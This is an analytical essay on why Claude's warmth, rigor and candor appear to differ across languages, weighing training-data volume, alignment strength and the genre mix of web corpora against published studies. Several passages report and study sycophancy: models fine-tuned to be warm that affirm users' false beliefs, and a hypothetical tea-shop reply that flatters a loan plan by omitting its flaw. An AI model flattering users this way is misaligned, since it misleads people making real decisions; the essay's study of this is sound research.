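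The statistical evidence for that reduction is fairly weak (p = 0.045), and ordinary translation problems account for some of the other failures. For example, when the tool name "Explore" became the Spanish verb "explorar", Haiku's score on that instruction fell from 1.00 to 0.22. Mason predicts that a constitution made of commands could also align a model differently in different languages, but this is untested. The experiment also doesn't quite match Claude's situation, because Mason changed the language of the instructions and kept the user's language fixed. If Anthropic trains Claude on one English constitution, only the user's language changes.

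### Does the amount of data fit the pattern?

Anthropic's suggestion that training works better where data is abundant can be compared with public corpora. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) lists the sizes of several. English makes up 55% of the tokens in the paper's own corpus, 35% in an earlier version of it, and 78% in FineWeb, so the share depends heavily on the corpus. EPFL's *FineWeb2-embedded* gives document counts for 20 of the other languages in FineWeb. The token shares below, except for English, are estimates that assume documents in every other language have the same average length.

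| Language | Documents | Share of tokens | Where Claude stands out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 24 billion | 78% | Rigor, caution, depth |
| Russian | 605 million | About 2.7% | Rigor |
| Dutch | 134 million | About 0.6% | Candor |
| Indonesian | 93 million | About 0.4% | Execution |
| Arabic | 58 million | About 0.3% | Warmth, deference, brevity |
| Hindi | Not listed | Unknown | Warmth |

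At first sight, the amount of data in each language fits well with how rigorous Claude is in it. English and Russian have the most documents, and Claude is most rigorous in those two languages. Of the five languages with document counts, Arabic has the fewest, and Hindi also has far less web text than Russian. If the amount of data were unrelated to rigor, there would be only about a 1 in 190 chance that the two languages with the most data, out of twenty, would also be the two most rigorous.

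That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. English and Russian both have large scientific and technical literatures, so the genre hypothesis predicts the same result. Claude's corpus may also have quite different proportions, and the amount of pretraining text is only a rough guide to the amount of post-training data. The table includes the six languages because Claude is extreme in them, and choosing extreme cases tends to exaggerate a pattern. Even in a random sample of six languages, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with about 0.44 for all twenty.

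The amount of data explains some details less well. FineWeb has roughly 30 times as much English as Russian, but only about 10 times as much Russian as Arabic. If rigor rose steadily with the amount of data, even on a logarithmic scale, Claude's Russian should be closer in rigor to its Arabic than to its English. The benefit of more data may level off, and Russian may have enough text to get most of it. But then Claude's Chinese should be about as rigorous as its Russian, because FineWeb has 578 million Chinese documents. Anthropic's plots cover all twenty languages, so comparing the positions of languages like these would test the explanation better than comparing only the six extremes.

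Claude leans toward candor in English, but it does so most strongly in Dutch, which has less than 1% as much text. More data therefore can't explain why Dutch is ahead.

### Which way a gap points

If alignment training works less well in Hindi, that could explain why Claude falls short of its intended character there, but not why it is warmer, since a poorly aligned assistant could just as well be cold and pedantic.

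A simple model shows what is missing. Let $v^*$ be the intended position on the warmth-to-rigor axis, with positive numbers for warmth. Let $b_L$ be the model's position in language $L$ before alignment training, and $\alpha_L$ the share of the distance to the target that alignment training closes. The remaining error is

$$v_L - v^* = (1 - \alpha_L)(b_L - v^*).$$

Alignment training determines how much of the error remains, but the direction of the error depends on something earlier in training. The genre mix of the pretraining text is one candidate, and on this account the two explanations are compatible. Russian manuals and Hindi personal writing could give the model different starting points in the two languages, and weak alignment training could leave part of that difference in place.

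A defender of the alignment view has a good answer, which is that the starting point need not differ between languages. Anthropic measured each language against the average of all conversations, not against an intended position. Its constitution names warmth, caution and honesty among Claude's core values but doesn't specify how they should vary across languages. Three invented cases, each with a target of zero, show how much this matters:

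| Case | Start, A and B | Distance closed, A and B | Final position, A and B | Compared with their average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same start, uneven alignment | +1.0, +1.0 | 90%, 60% | +0.10, +0.40 | −0.15, +0.15 |
| Different starts, equal alignment | −0.5, +0.5 | 60%, 60% | −0.20, +0.20 | −0.20, +0.20 |
| Different starts, uneven alignment | −0.5, +0.5 | 90%, 60% | −0.05, +0.20 | −0.13, +0.13 |

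In all three cases, the model seems rigorous in language A and warm in language B, with gaps of similar size. In the first case, it is a little too warm in both languages and seems rigorous in A only in comparison with B.

The shared warmth could come from early post-training. Bhatia and colleagues note that synthetic fine-tuning data is often biased toward agreeable answers, as Alpaca was. If an agreeable manner transfers easily to every language and later training in rigor transfers less well, Claude would end up warmest where the later training was weakest. The direction would then come from early post-training, not from pretraining or genre. However, this explanation does not fit Dutch well. If all languages shared the same start and alignment improved with data, English should be at one end of every axis, but on candor it isn't.

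Differences in ability could also explain why Claude would be less critical in Hindi than in Russian. Finding the flaw in a business plan's sales forecast is harder than praising the plan, and harder still for someone who reads the language poorly. A model with weaker Hindi might notice fewer problems and fill its reply with encouragement, even if it were equally willing to criticize in every language. Jain and Chopra found that models give lower-quality advice in Hindi, which is consistent with this explanation, but they did not measure warmth. If ability is the cause, Claude should be nearly as critical in Hindi as in Russian when a plan's faults are obvious, and the gap should widen as the faults become harder to spot.

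## Do languages differ in the genres of their training text?

Languages do differ in the genres of their training text, as the first premise of the genre hypothesis holds. In public web corpora, Nepali text is mostly news, while German text has slightly more pages that sell or persuade than pages that narrate. But the hypothesis also requires Russian and English training text to contain more professional writing than Hindi and Arabic text. The evidence for that is much weaker, and for Hindi it depends on whether journalism counts as professional writing.

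### How researchers label genre

Nobody can read billions of pages, so researchers label a sample by hand and train a classifier to label the rest. Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*, describe the classifier behind the genre labels in the HPLT corpora. Their hand-labeled collection contains 72,504 web pages in 16 languages. The labels consist of nine broad genres, some of which divide further, for a total of 25:

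| Broad genre | Narrower genres within it |
| --- | --- |
| Narrative | News report, sports report, personal blog |
| Informational description | Encyclopedia article, research article, description of a thing or person, FAQ, legal terms |
| Informational persuasion | Sales page, editorial or news blog |
| Opinion | Review, opinion blog, advice, religious blog or sermon |
| How-to | Recipe |
| Spoken | Interview |
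| Interactive discussion, lyrical, machine-translated | None |

A page can have more than one genre label. One Swedish page begins with the author's breakfast before a berry-picking trip and ends with a recipe for scrambled eggs, so it counts as both a blog and a recipe. Hybrids like this make up as much as a quarter of the web.

The classifier was trained on pages in English, Finnish, French, Swedish and Turkish. Its average F1 score across them was 77%, or 79% when it was trained only on pages with a single genre. For comparison, two people labeling the same pages agreed about 78% of the time in French, 80% in Finnish and 84% in Swedish. When Henriksson and colleagues set aside the 24% of pages with the most doubtful labels, the classifier's score rose above 90%, so most of its errors seem to involve pages with no clear genre. They give the example of an appeal to give up meat on Mondays,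 which tries to persuade readers but isn't selling anything.

The classifier does worse in languages it hasn't been trained on. Leaving one of the five languages out of training lowered the score in that language by about 7 points on average. In 11 other languages, used only for testing, the score averaged 66%. The score was 79% in Hindi, 64% in Arabic and 51% in Japanese, though the test sets were small, with 160 pages in Hindi and 92 in Arabic. Russian is not among the 16 languages, so these tests don't measure how well the classifier handles it.

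### How errors distort a comparison

For comparing languages, what matters most is whether the classifier makes the same errors in each of them. Let $p$ be the true share of a genre, $s$ the share of its pages that the classifier finds, and $f$ the share of other pages that it wrongly adds. The measured share is then

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1 - p).$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same in two languages, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $s - f$, so errors only make the gap look smaller. But if the classifier detects a larger share of the genre's text in one language than in the other, it can show a gap where none exists.

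Classifier errors can greatly distort estimates of a language's genre mix. Repo, Skantsi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the English Web*, trained a classifier on English pages alone and tested it on French. It found only 17% of the French persuasive pages and labeled 48% of them as descriptive. A classifier trained on French found 73%. Persuasive pages made up 24% of the French sample, but the English-trained classifier, which wrongly labeled about 1% of the other pages as persuasive, would have put their share at about 5%.

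The newer classifier was trained on five languages and transfers better, but its training data did not include Hindi, Arabic or Russian. A measured gap of 5 points between two of those three languages could easily be an error, but a gap of 50 points almost certainly reflects a real difference in the pages.

### Neighboring languages with different webs

Some of the clearest differences are between closely related languages. In *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) collected 38 million texts in seven South Slavic languages in 2024, using the same crawler and processing for all seven. They labeled the texts with a simpler classifier that has nine genres. Its average F1 score across genres was 0.89 in Croatian, 0.91 in Macedonian and 0.94 in Slovenian, so labeling errors should matter less here than in most comparisons.

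News makes up more than 70% of the texts in Bosnian, Macedonian and Montenegrin, but 30 to 40% in Croatian and Slovenian. Promotional texts make up 12 to 20% in Slovenian, Croatian and Bulgarian, more than in the other four languages. Forum texts account for 10 to 13% in Bulgarian, Serbian and Slovenian, but less than 5% in Bosnian, Macedonian and Montenegrin.

News is about twice as common in the Bosnian corpus as in the Croatian one. Grammar can hardly explain the difference, because speakers of the two languages understand each other easily. The researchers relied partly on web addresses to tell the languages apart, assigning every site under Croatia's .hr domain to Croatian. Two models trained on these corpora would learn nearly the same language from very different mixes of genres.

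In *CLASSLA-web*, Ljubešić and Kuzman (2024) studied an earlier crawl of the same seven webs and found that national wealth explained the main differences well. News dominated in less developed countries, while more developed ones had more promotional and opinionated text. This makes sense, since richer countries have more businesses that can pay for websites and more customers for them to reach. But wealth is correlated with many other features of a society, so it is risky to attribute any difference between these languages to genre.

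The link with wealth fits some wider comparisons and not others. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen and colleagues report the following shares of web pages:

| Language | Narrative | Informational persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bengali | 77% | Not given |
| Kannada | 73% | Not given |
| Malayalam | 79% | Not given |
| Nepali | 84% | Not given |
| Odia | 81% | Not given |
| Czech | 27% | 37% |
| Danish | 24% | 33% |
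| Dutch | 27% | 32% |
| French | 25% | 32% |
| German | 27% | 31% |
| Polish | 28% | 36% |
| Slovak | 27% | 36% |

Most of the persuasive pages are sales pages, and news reports are the most common kind of narrative. Wealth could explain the contrast between the European and South Asian languages. But within Europe, persuasion is most common in Czech, Polish and Slovak, even though Denmark and Germany are richer than the Czech Republic, Poland and Slovakia. A pattern found in seven Balkan and Alpine national webs is therefore a poor basis for guessing the genre mix of Russian or Arabic web text.

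Very small corpora can be even more lopsided. In up to 25 of the HPLT 3.0 corpora, more than half of the pages come from biblical websites, and in Bemba, a language of Zambia, nearly all do. Half of the Esperanto pages are encyclopedia articles. The twenty languages in Anthropic's study have far more text than these, so no single kind of website is likely to dominate any of them to that extent.

### What sampling does to the figures

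Genre figures can depend as much on how researchers find pages as on how they label them. Repo and colleagues compared hand-labeled pages in English, Finnish, French and Swedish. The English pages came from Google searches for common three-word phrases, and the others came from web crawls. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues later used the classifier to label English pages that also came from crawls (*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, 2025). The table shows their figures next to those of Repo and colleagues.

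| Genre | English (search) | English (crawl) | Finnish | French | Swedish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrative | 36.5% | 18.1% | 35.0% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Informational description | 19.2% | 27.1% | 17.0% | 20.7% | 27.7% |
| Opinion | 16.2% | 5.4% | 15.2% | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| Interactive discussion | 6.8% | 6.5% | 6.3% | 8.0% | 3.6% |
| How-to | 3.1% | 1.8% | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| Informational persuasion | 2.8% | 10.8% | 20.0% | 24.2% | 16.8% |
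| More than one genre | 11.7% | 23.6% | 0% | 14.2% | 13.9% |

The English search results contain two and a half times as much opinion as the French or Swedish text and a small fraction of the persuasion. In the crawled English pages, opinion is about as common as in French and Swedish, and persuasion is four times as common as in the search results. The two English samples also differ in who labeled them, so sampling may not account for the whole difference. But Henriksson and colleagues think sampling explains most of the differences between the hand-labeled corpora, because web crawls contain more commercial pages and legal notices than Google results do.

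None of the Finnish pages have more than one label, whereas about 14% of the French and Swedish pages do. This probably reflects how the annotators worked, since Finnish websites surely mix genres too.

These figures are all shares of pages, but a model learns from tokens. In the Finnish sample, persuasive pages averaged 301 words and discussions averaged 2,017. Persuasion made up 20% of the pages but about 8% of the words, while discussion made up 6% of the pages but 18% of the words. A few very long forum threads probably account for much of this difference, so another sample might give quite different numbers. Still, the share of words is closer to what matters in the mixture formula, but few published comparisons report it.

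### Hindi, Arabic and Russian

The explanation of Claude's two replies about the business plan relied on the assumption that Hindi training text contains more personal or conversational writing than Russian training text. *Towards better structured and less noisy Web data* (Laippala, Salmela and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence about the Hindi text. Annotators labeled random pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, by genre. Of 161 Hindi pages, 82 were narrative, 26 descriptive and 12 persuasive. Only 6 were opinion, which includes advice, and 1 was a discussion.

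Laippala and colleagues then ran an automatic classifier on OSCAR, a much larger web corpus. It labeled the vast majority of the Hindi pages as narrative, and did the same in Bengali, Urdu and Swahili. The researchers caution that their data collection and processing may be partly responsible. But the result agrees with the hand-labeled sample and with the figures for other South Asian languages in HPLT 3.0, where the narrative pages are mostly news.

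Whether this makes Hindi text less professional than English depends on what "professional" means. News is professional writing in the ordinary sense, because reporters write it for work. Anthropic may have meant something narrower, such as reports, papers and technical documents. The closest available labels are description and persuasion, but they also cover Wikipedia articles and other pages that people don't write for work. The table includes only pages with a single label. It uses the crawled English pages from Burchell and colleagues and adds Indonesian, for which Laippala and colleagues labeled 1,190 pages.

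| Genres counted as professional | English | Hindi | Indonesian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description and persuasion | 51% | 26% | 42% |
| Description, persuasion and narrative | 76% | 82% | 77% |

Under the narrow definition, English has about twice Hindi's share of professional text, as the genre hypothesis requires. Under the broad definition, Hindi's share is 6 points higher, which is about the margin of error for a sample this small. The broad definition also includes personal blogs, which are part of the narrative genre.

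The narrow result gives the hypothesis some support but changes what it implies about Hindi. If news has taken the place of the missing reports and manuals, Hindi text is no more intimate than English text. News reports rarely address the reader or mention private feelings, as Biber and Conrad point out, so they are an unlikely source of playful encouragement. A defender could argue that Claude is less rigorous in Hindi because it was trained on fewer Hindi texts that examine evidence closely, and that its warmth comes from post-training. That is reasonable, but it means dropping the claim that Claude learned its warmth from the genres of Hindi text.

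The original idea could still hold if personal blogs make up a large part of the 82 narrative pages, but Laippala and colleagues report only broad genres for the Hindi sample, so we can't tell whether they do. Hindi speakers' private messages to friends, however warm, could also matter less than they seem to, because a web crawler can't reach most of them.

Arabic seems to have a different genre mix from Hindi. The largest category in the Arabic sample contained 32 of 92 pages, or about a third, compared with half in Hindi. Arabic is also not one of the languages where the automatic labels were overwhelmingly narrative. Claude is warmest in Arabic and Hindi, so if their genre mixes do differ, a single simple genre explanation is unlikely to account for its warmth in both. However, 92 pages are too few to say much, and the classifier is less accurate in Arabic than in Hindi.

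None of the hand-labeled collections includes Russian, and Oepen and colleagues print genre shares for only some languages, not including Russian, Hindi or Arabic. But they have released genre labels for individual pages in 104 languages and a dashboard of statistics for each corpus. Comparing Russian with Hindi would therefore take little new work beyond having Russian speakers check a sample of the labels.

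Chinese may be a useful comparison in the meantime. In the sample from Laippala and colleagues, 104 of 317 Chinese pages (33%) were persuasive, compared with 7% of Hindi pages. The project drew both samples from the same archive and used the same guidelines for both, and the difference is far too large to be chance. If sales pages count as professional writing, the genre hypothesis predicts that Claude should be considerably more rigorous in Chinese than in Hindi.

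### From a web crawl to a training corpus

Anthropic and the other leading laboratories do not publish their training corpora, so the figures above all describe public data. A laboratory's own choices could change the genre mix at several points.

Burchell and colleagues used a pipeline that extracts text only from HTML, the format of ordinary web pages. Many research papers, contracts and business reports are PDFs, so the public figures probably understate the share of professional writing in every language. Adding PDFs would raise that share most in languages whose companies, courts and universities put many documents online. English and probably Russian would gain more than Hindi, since much of India's professional writing is in English.

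The same pipeline leaves out comment sections, pages with fewer than 500 characters and pages whose lines average fewer than five words. These rules sensibly remove clutter, but they also remove conversation, because people chat in comments and short lines. The loss could be greater in languages whose speakers do more of their writing that way.

Quality filters can either widen or narrow a gap between languages. Suppose that explanatory pages make up 40% of the crawl in language A and 10% in language B, and that a filter keeps half of the explanatory pages in both languages. The result depends on how many of the other pages it keeps:

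| Other pages kept | Explanatory share, A | Explanatory share, B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (no preference) | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| 10% | 77% | 36% | 41 points |
| 1% | 97% | 85% | 12 points |

A filter that moderately favors textbook-like prose makes the corpora of these two languages less alike, while one that favors it very strongly makes both read like textbooks. Without knowing the filter, we therefore can't use the genre mix of a raw crawl to predict even the size of the gap in the final corpus.

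Oepen and colleagues tested a milder filter, which scores pages by features such as length, odd characters and consistency of language. Spanish models trained on the lowest-scoring pages did clearly worse than a model trained on a random sample. A model trained only on the highest-scoring pages did not do clearly better, possibly because those pages were too similar to one another. Developers thus have some reason to keep a variety of pages. But tests like these measure knowledge and comprehension, so a filter could improve test scores and still remove most advice columns.

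Removing duplicates also affects the genre mix. In an earlier HPLT release, the most common narrower genres were personal blogs and encyclopedia articles. In HPLT 3.0, they are news reports and sales pages. Oepen and colleagues think this is probably because they removed near-copies across all crawls, while the earlier release removed them only within each crawl. They kept the older method for English, Russian and Chinese because the newer one would have required too much computation. The Russian corpus may therefore contain a larger share of blogs and encyclopedia articles than the Hindi one simply because the researchers removed duplicates differently.

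Adding machine-translated text can largely replace a language's own genre mix with that of the source text. Oepen and colleagues translated about 128 billion tokens of English, including 28 billion from a collection of educational web pages, into 36 languages and language varieties. This produced about 3.3 trillion tokens, an average of roughly 92 billion for each. By comparison, HPLT 3.0 has 81 billion tokens of ordinary web text in Ukrainian and 3.2 billion in Basque. A developer who used all of the Basque translations would train a model on almost 30 times as much translated English as Basque web text, and the model would mostly learn the genres of a filtered English corpus. The 36 include Dutch but not Hindi, Arabic or Russian.

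Other translated pages get into corpora by accident. The classifier labeled 3.3% of the English pages in the earlier HPLT corpus as machine-translated, and the annotators in Laippala's project found 5 such pages among the 161 in Hindi. Native or fluent speakers checked HPLT 3.0 for unnatural text of any kind, including spam and obvious machine translation. They estimated that it made up 2 to 5% of the Russian texts and 1 to 6% of the Hindi texts, so this problem is no reason to expect a difference between the two. The judgments are subjective, though. One Czech annotator marked 34% of the texts as unnatural and another marked 1%.

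The share of such text seems to be rising. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues inspected the largest websites in their 2024 crawl of the western South Slavic languages and found that sites with mostly machine-generated, machine-translated or badly garbled text supplied 15% of all texts, up from 1% in the crawl from 2021 and 2022. They removed these sites, but a developer who doesn't check each language by hand might keep them. A genre classifier can label a page written by a chatbot as a news report, and a new model trained on that page can pick up the older model's style.

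## Does genre carry values or only style?

In a hypothetical example, someone who wants to borrow money to open a tea shop gets three replies. The shop has a good location, but its sales forecast is based on one busy Saturday.

| Reply | What the owner learns |
| --- | --- |
| "The forecast is far too high, because it rests on one busy Saturday. Count weekday customers before you borrow. The location is good." | Good location, forecast too high, count customers before borrowing |
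| "You've found a lovely spot! Before you borrow, do count your weekday customers, because the forecast rests on one busy Saturday and is far too high." | Good location, forecast too high, count customers before borrowing |
| "You've found a lovely spot, and your excitement is catching. Time to talk to the bank!" | Good location, borrow now |

The first two replies differ in tone and order but would lead the owner to the same decision. The third leaves out the flaw, and that omission might lead the owner to take on a loan. Training on a corpus full of reports and manuals could easily make a model give the first reply instead of the second. If genres carry values as well as style, it should also make the model less likely to give the third.

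### Rewriting one reply in the tone of another

The right-hand column suggests a way to test whether two replies to the same request differ in values or only in style. A researcher can rewrite one reply in the tone of the other, without adding or removing information, and then compare the facts, the grade for the plan and the advice in each. If all three match, the replies differed only in style. A mismatch in any of them probably reflects a difference in values, although a model may also leave out a flaw because it failed to detect it. Asking the model directly whether the forecast is sound would help distinguish these two explanations.

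By this test, the politeness, humor and playfulness that Anthropic found in Claude's Hindi and Arabic replies are style. The corrections and requests for evidence that it found in English and Russian replies count as values, because they change what the user learns. Praise for a person's ideas could be either, depending on whether it raises the grade.

Hedges are harder to classify, because changing "far too high" to "perhaps a little optimistic" in a comment on a forecast softens the tone but also weakens the claim. Such cases can be settled by asking native readers of each version how likely the forecast is to come true. If one group says 20% and the other 60%, the softer wording has removed information.

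The test may also give too little weight to order. A reply that mentions the forecast after eight paragraphs of praise contains the same facts as a blunt one, but a busy owner may never read that far. A stricter version would give readers only a minute with each reply.

Language models could probably do the rewriting. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analyzed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models made writing styles more alike without changing the overall meaning. But a reply can keep most of its overall meaning and still lose its one important caveat. Researchers could check for this by having the model rewrite some replies in their original tone and counting the facts that go missing.

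### Training on tone alone

The tone of a single reply can usually be changed without changing its content, but a trained model may link the two. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) looked for such a link. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real chatbot conversations, rewrote each chatbot reply to be warmer while keeping its content, and fine-tuned five models on the results.

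They measured warmth with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by comparing how probable a text is after openings such as "The friend said" and "The stranger said". In simplified form, the score is

$$\text{warmth}(x) = \log \frac{p(x \mid \text{The friend said})}{p(x \mid \text{The stranger said})}.$$

The fine-tuning therefore made the models write less like a stranger and more like a friend, which is similar to a change in genre.

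The warm models made more mistakes on questions with known answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and it reached 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), most models deny that coughing prevents a heart attack, while a warmer one might call it "an interesting response".

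These models failed the tone test because the facts they gave changed along with their manner. Lost ability doesn't seem to be the reason, since four of the five did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the smallest got worse on only one. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but an increase of 7 points remained after Ibrahim and colleagues controlled for length.

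The rewritten replies should have contained the same facts as the originals, so training on them seemed unlikely to make the models less accurate. One plausible explanation for the drop in accuracy is that the models had already learned from human writing that warm people avoid contradicting others. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship. If this explanation is right, pretraining had linked a value to a style, and fine-tuning on the style brought out the value too. The genre hypothesis depends on this kind of link, but the link could also have come from the models' earlier post-training. The rewriting may also have weakened some corrections it was supposed to preserve.

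Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on direct, concise and emotionally neutral versions of the same replies, a style much like professional writing. Depending on the test, error rates rose by as much as 3 points or fell by as much as 13. Training on friendly replies lowered accuracy more consistently than training on businesslike ones raised it. If genres have similar effects, a large share of friendly personal writing in Hindi would affect accuracy more than a large share of manuals in Russian. However, the available samples of Hindi web text are mostly news.

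### Where the noun-heavy style comes from

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) gives a good reason not to infer from an assistant's report-like English that its pretraining text contained many reports. The researchers collected 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, blogs, podcast transcripts and film scripts, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave six models the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the output with the second human passage on 66 of Biber's linguistic features.

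The models were GPT-4o, its smaller version GPT-4o Mini, and four versions of Llama 3. Two of the Llama models were base models and two had been through instruction tuning. For GPT-4o, the features that differed most from human writing included these:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present participial clauses | "Leaning on his stick, he crossed the road" | 5.3 times |
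| "That" clauses as subjects | "That he won surprised us" | 2.6 times |
| Nouns formed from verbs or adjectives | "Development", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
| Phrases joined by "and" | "Clear and simple rules" | 1.9 times |
| Passive verbs with no agent | "Mistakes were made" | About half |

The tuned Llama models had a similar noun-heavy style, while the base models used most stylistic features at close to human rates. A base model and its tuned version share pretraining text, so the difference between them must come from tuning. The larger models deviated from human style in much the same ways as the smaller ones.

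The tuned style doesn't match any one human genre either. GPT-4o's prose is full of nouns ending in "-tion", like official letters, but it uses far fewer passives than they do. It also overuses words such as "tapestry", which appeared in 23% of its outputs, and "camaraderie", which was about 160 times as common as in the human texts. Reinhart and colleagues point out that such words would be unremarkable in fiction but stand out in news or academic writing.

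The newer *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) finds similarly dense writing when language models paraphrase scientific texts, with more complex sentences and denser vocabulary than in the originals. But the models studied in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* differ from human writers in different ways depending on the genre, and they generally imitate storytelling more easily than some other aspects of style.

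These results weaken Hart and colleagues' argument that models sound formal because their training data is formal, but genre mix may still affect style. Every model in Reinhart and colleagues' experiment was given 500 words of human text to continue, which made the genre obvious, and genre mix should matter mainly when the genre is unclear. The experiment was also entirely in English, so it can't show whether tuning produces the same style in Hindi and Russian.

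### What a model learns from one genre

*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how genre affects pretraining. The researchers trained models with 1.71 billion parameters from scratch, each on up to 100 billion tokens of English web pages, and most on only one genre. They used the same genre classifier as the HPLT corpora, and chose a lightly cleaned version of the crawl because cleaning might have removed more of some genres than of others.

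They then gave each model nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, with no worked examples. The table shows the average accuracy at the end of training.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Pages that both instruct and inform | 46.5% |
| Random sample of the whole crawl | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of a thing or person | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| How-to | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 44.1% |
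| Informational description | 43.7% |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1% |
| Spoken | 42.2% |
| News reports | 41.8% |
| Informational persuasion | 39.3% |
| Machine-translated | 37.4% |
| Lyrical | 35.8% |

Different genres helped with different tests. Informational description did best on school science questions and on a broad exam covering 57 subjects. How-to text was among the best for everyday physical reasoning, such as how to handle objects, but among the worst on the broad exam. Narrative and opinion both did well on questions about social situations, and opinion also did well on common sense.

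Myntti and colleagues also trained models on equal mixtures of genres. A mixture of how-to pages, descriptions, and pages that both instruct and inform scored 46.6%. Adding opinion raised the score to 47.5%, the best result in the study and slightly above the 46.6% scored by a model trained on FineWeb. Adding narrative as well lowered it to 47.2%, and then adding discussion lowered it to 46.4%. They trained only one model on each mixture, so differences of less than a point could be due to chance.

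Narrative also improved social reasoning only slightly. On the test of social situations, the largest improvement during training was about 3 percentage points, and pages that both instruct and inform produced about the same improvement as narrative. This is weak evidence that stories make a model good at social reasoning.

Even a large improvement would have been in ability rather than values. A model needs some social understanding to predict that criticism will hurt the owner of the tea shop. Its values affect whether it then softens the criticism, omits it or states it bluntly, and none of the nine tests measures that choice. A model could answer every social question correctly and use that understanding to comfort people or to flatter them.

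The study is still relevant to the genre hypothesis because it shows that genre affects more than style. Training on how-to pages makes a model sound like a manual, but it also gives the model more knowledge of handling objects and less of history or law. This makes it somewhat more plausible that genre also affects values.

But the results give little reason to treat professional writing as a single category. Informational description and persuasion are the two labels closest to Anthropic's phrase, and the models trained on them scored more than 4 points apart. Two languages could have equal shares of professional writing but quite different shares of these two genres. Opinion may matter more for feedback on a business plan, because it includes reviews and advice, where people judge things and recommend what to do. A test of the genre hypothesis should probably compare the shares of these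 narrower genres too.

### Moral language in different genres

It helps to know whether genres differ in values before asking whether a model picks up values from them. Comparing texts within one language removes differences between languages, but not between topics.

Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in German in *The Moralization Corpus*. They collected 11,503 short passages from seven genres, each containing at least one word that can signal a moral judgment, such as "freedom" or "guilt". Annotators decided whether each passage moralized, meaning that it used a moral value to support a demand. A complaint that the mayor ignores child poverty while wasting millions counts as moralizing, but a sentence about researchers who collected data on child poverty does not, even though it contains the same moral vocabulary.

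The annotators separated values from style, much as the tone test does, by making implied demands explicit. An annotator would restate "Women still earn less than men, even though equality is in the constitution" as "Women should be paid equally", so a politely implied demand counts as much as a blunt one.

| Genre | Passages that moralize |
| --- | --- |
| Parliamentary debates | 36.1% |
| Newspaper commentaries | 33.6% |
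| Newspaper interviews | 32.5% |
| Letters to the editor | 27.8% |
| Newspaper reports on court cases | 12.1% |
| Wikipedia discussions | 7.3% |
| Non-fiction books | 5.5% |

Passages from parliamentary debates were more than six times as likely to contain moralizing as passages from non-fiction books. The values also varied by genre. Fairness and cheating were especially common topics in Wikipedia discussions, where editors argue about rules. Non-fiction books contained more about oppression because many of them dealt with history and war.

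Genres within one language can thus differ greatly in the values they express, but the differences don't correspond to the division between professional and personal writing. Debates, commentaries, court reports and non-fiction books are all written for work, and they include both the highest and the lowest rates in the table. Letters to the editor and Wikipedia discussions, mostly written in people's own time, fall in between. Adding professional writing could therefore make a corpus either more or less moralizing, depending on the genre.

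Every passage contained a moral word, so the percentages don't measure how often moral words occur in each genre. If these words are also rarer in non-fiction than in debates, the real gap is wider than the one in the table. The percentages measure moralizing, which is different from rigor or a lack of warmth. Becker and colleagues did not count how often each genre encourages its readers or corrects their mistakes, though such a count would be more useful here.

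English shows a similar contrast. *MOKA* (2023) reports that news uses far more language about authority and its subversion than social media does, while social media uses more about fairness and cheating. It attributes this partly to topic, since news is often about politicians and the social media data includes a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal dispute. A news report about such a dispute might well use a lot of fairness language too.

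Counting moral words is also an uncertain way to measure values. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) describes a study that compared people's Facebook posts with their answers to a questionnaire about moral concerns. People who placed more importance on care, fairness or purity used more words about them, but this pattern did not hold for authority or loyalty. Authority is the value that most clearly separates news from social media in *MOKA*, so that difference may be weak evidence of what reporters value.

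### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied the genres in a model's pretraining text and then measured the warmth, rigor or other broad values in its replies. In the closest experiment, which was about politics, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) gave two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, extra pretraining on six English corpora of similar size (*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*). Three corpora came from news and three from Reddit, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning corpus from each source.

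The researchers then tested each model on the political compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social and an economic score from −10 to 10. RoBERTa can't hold a conversation, so they had it fill the blank in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". The models generally moved left after training on left-leaning text and right after training on right-leaning text, though most shifts were small. In the largest shift they highlight, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts.

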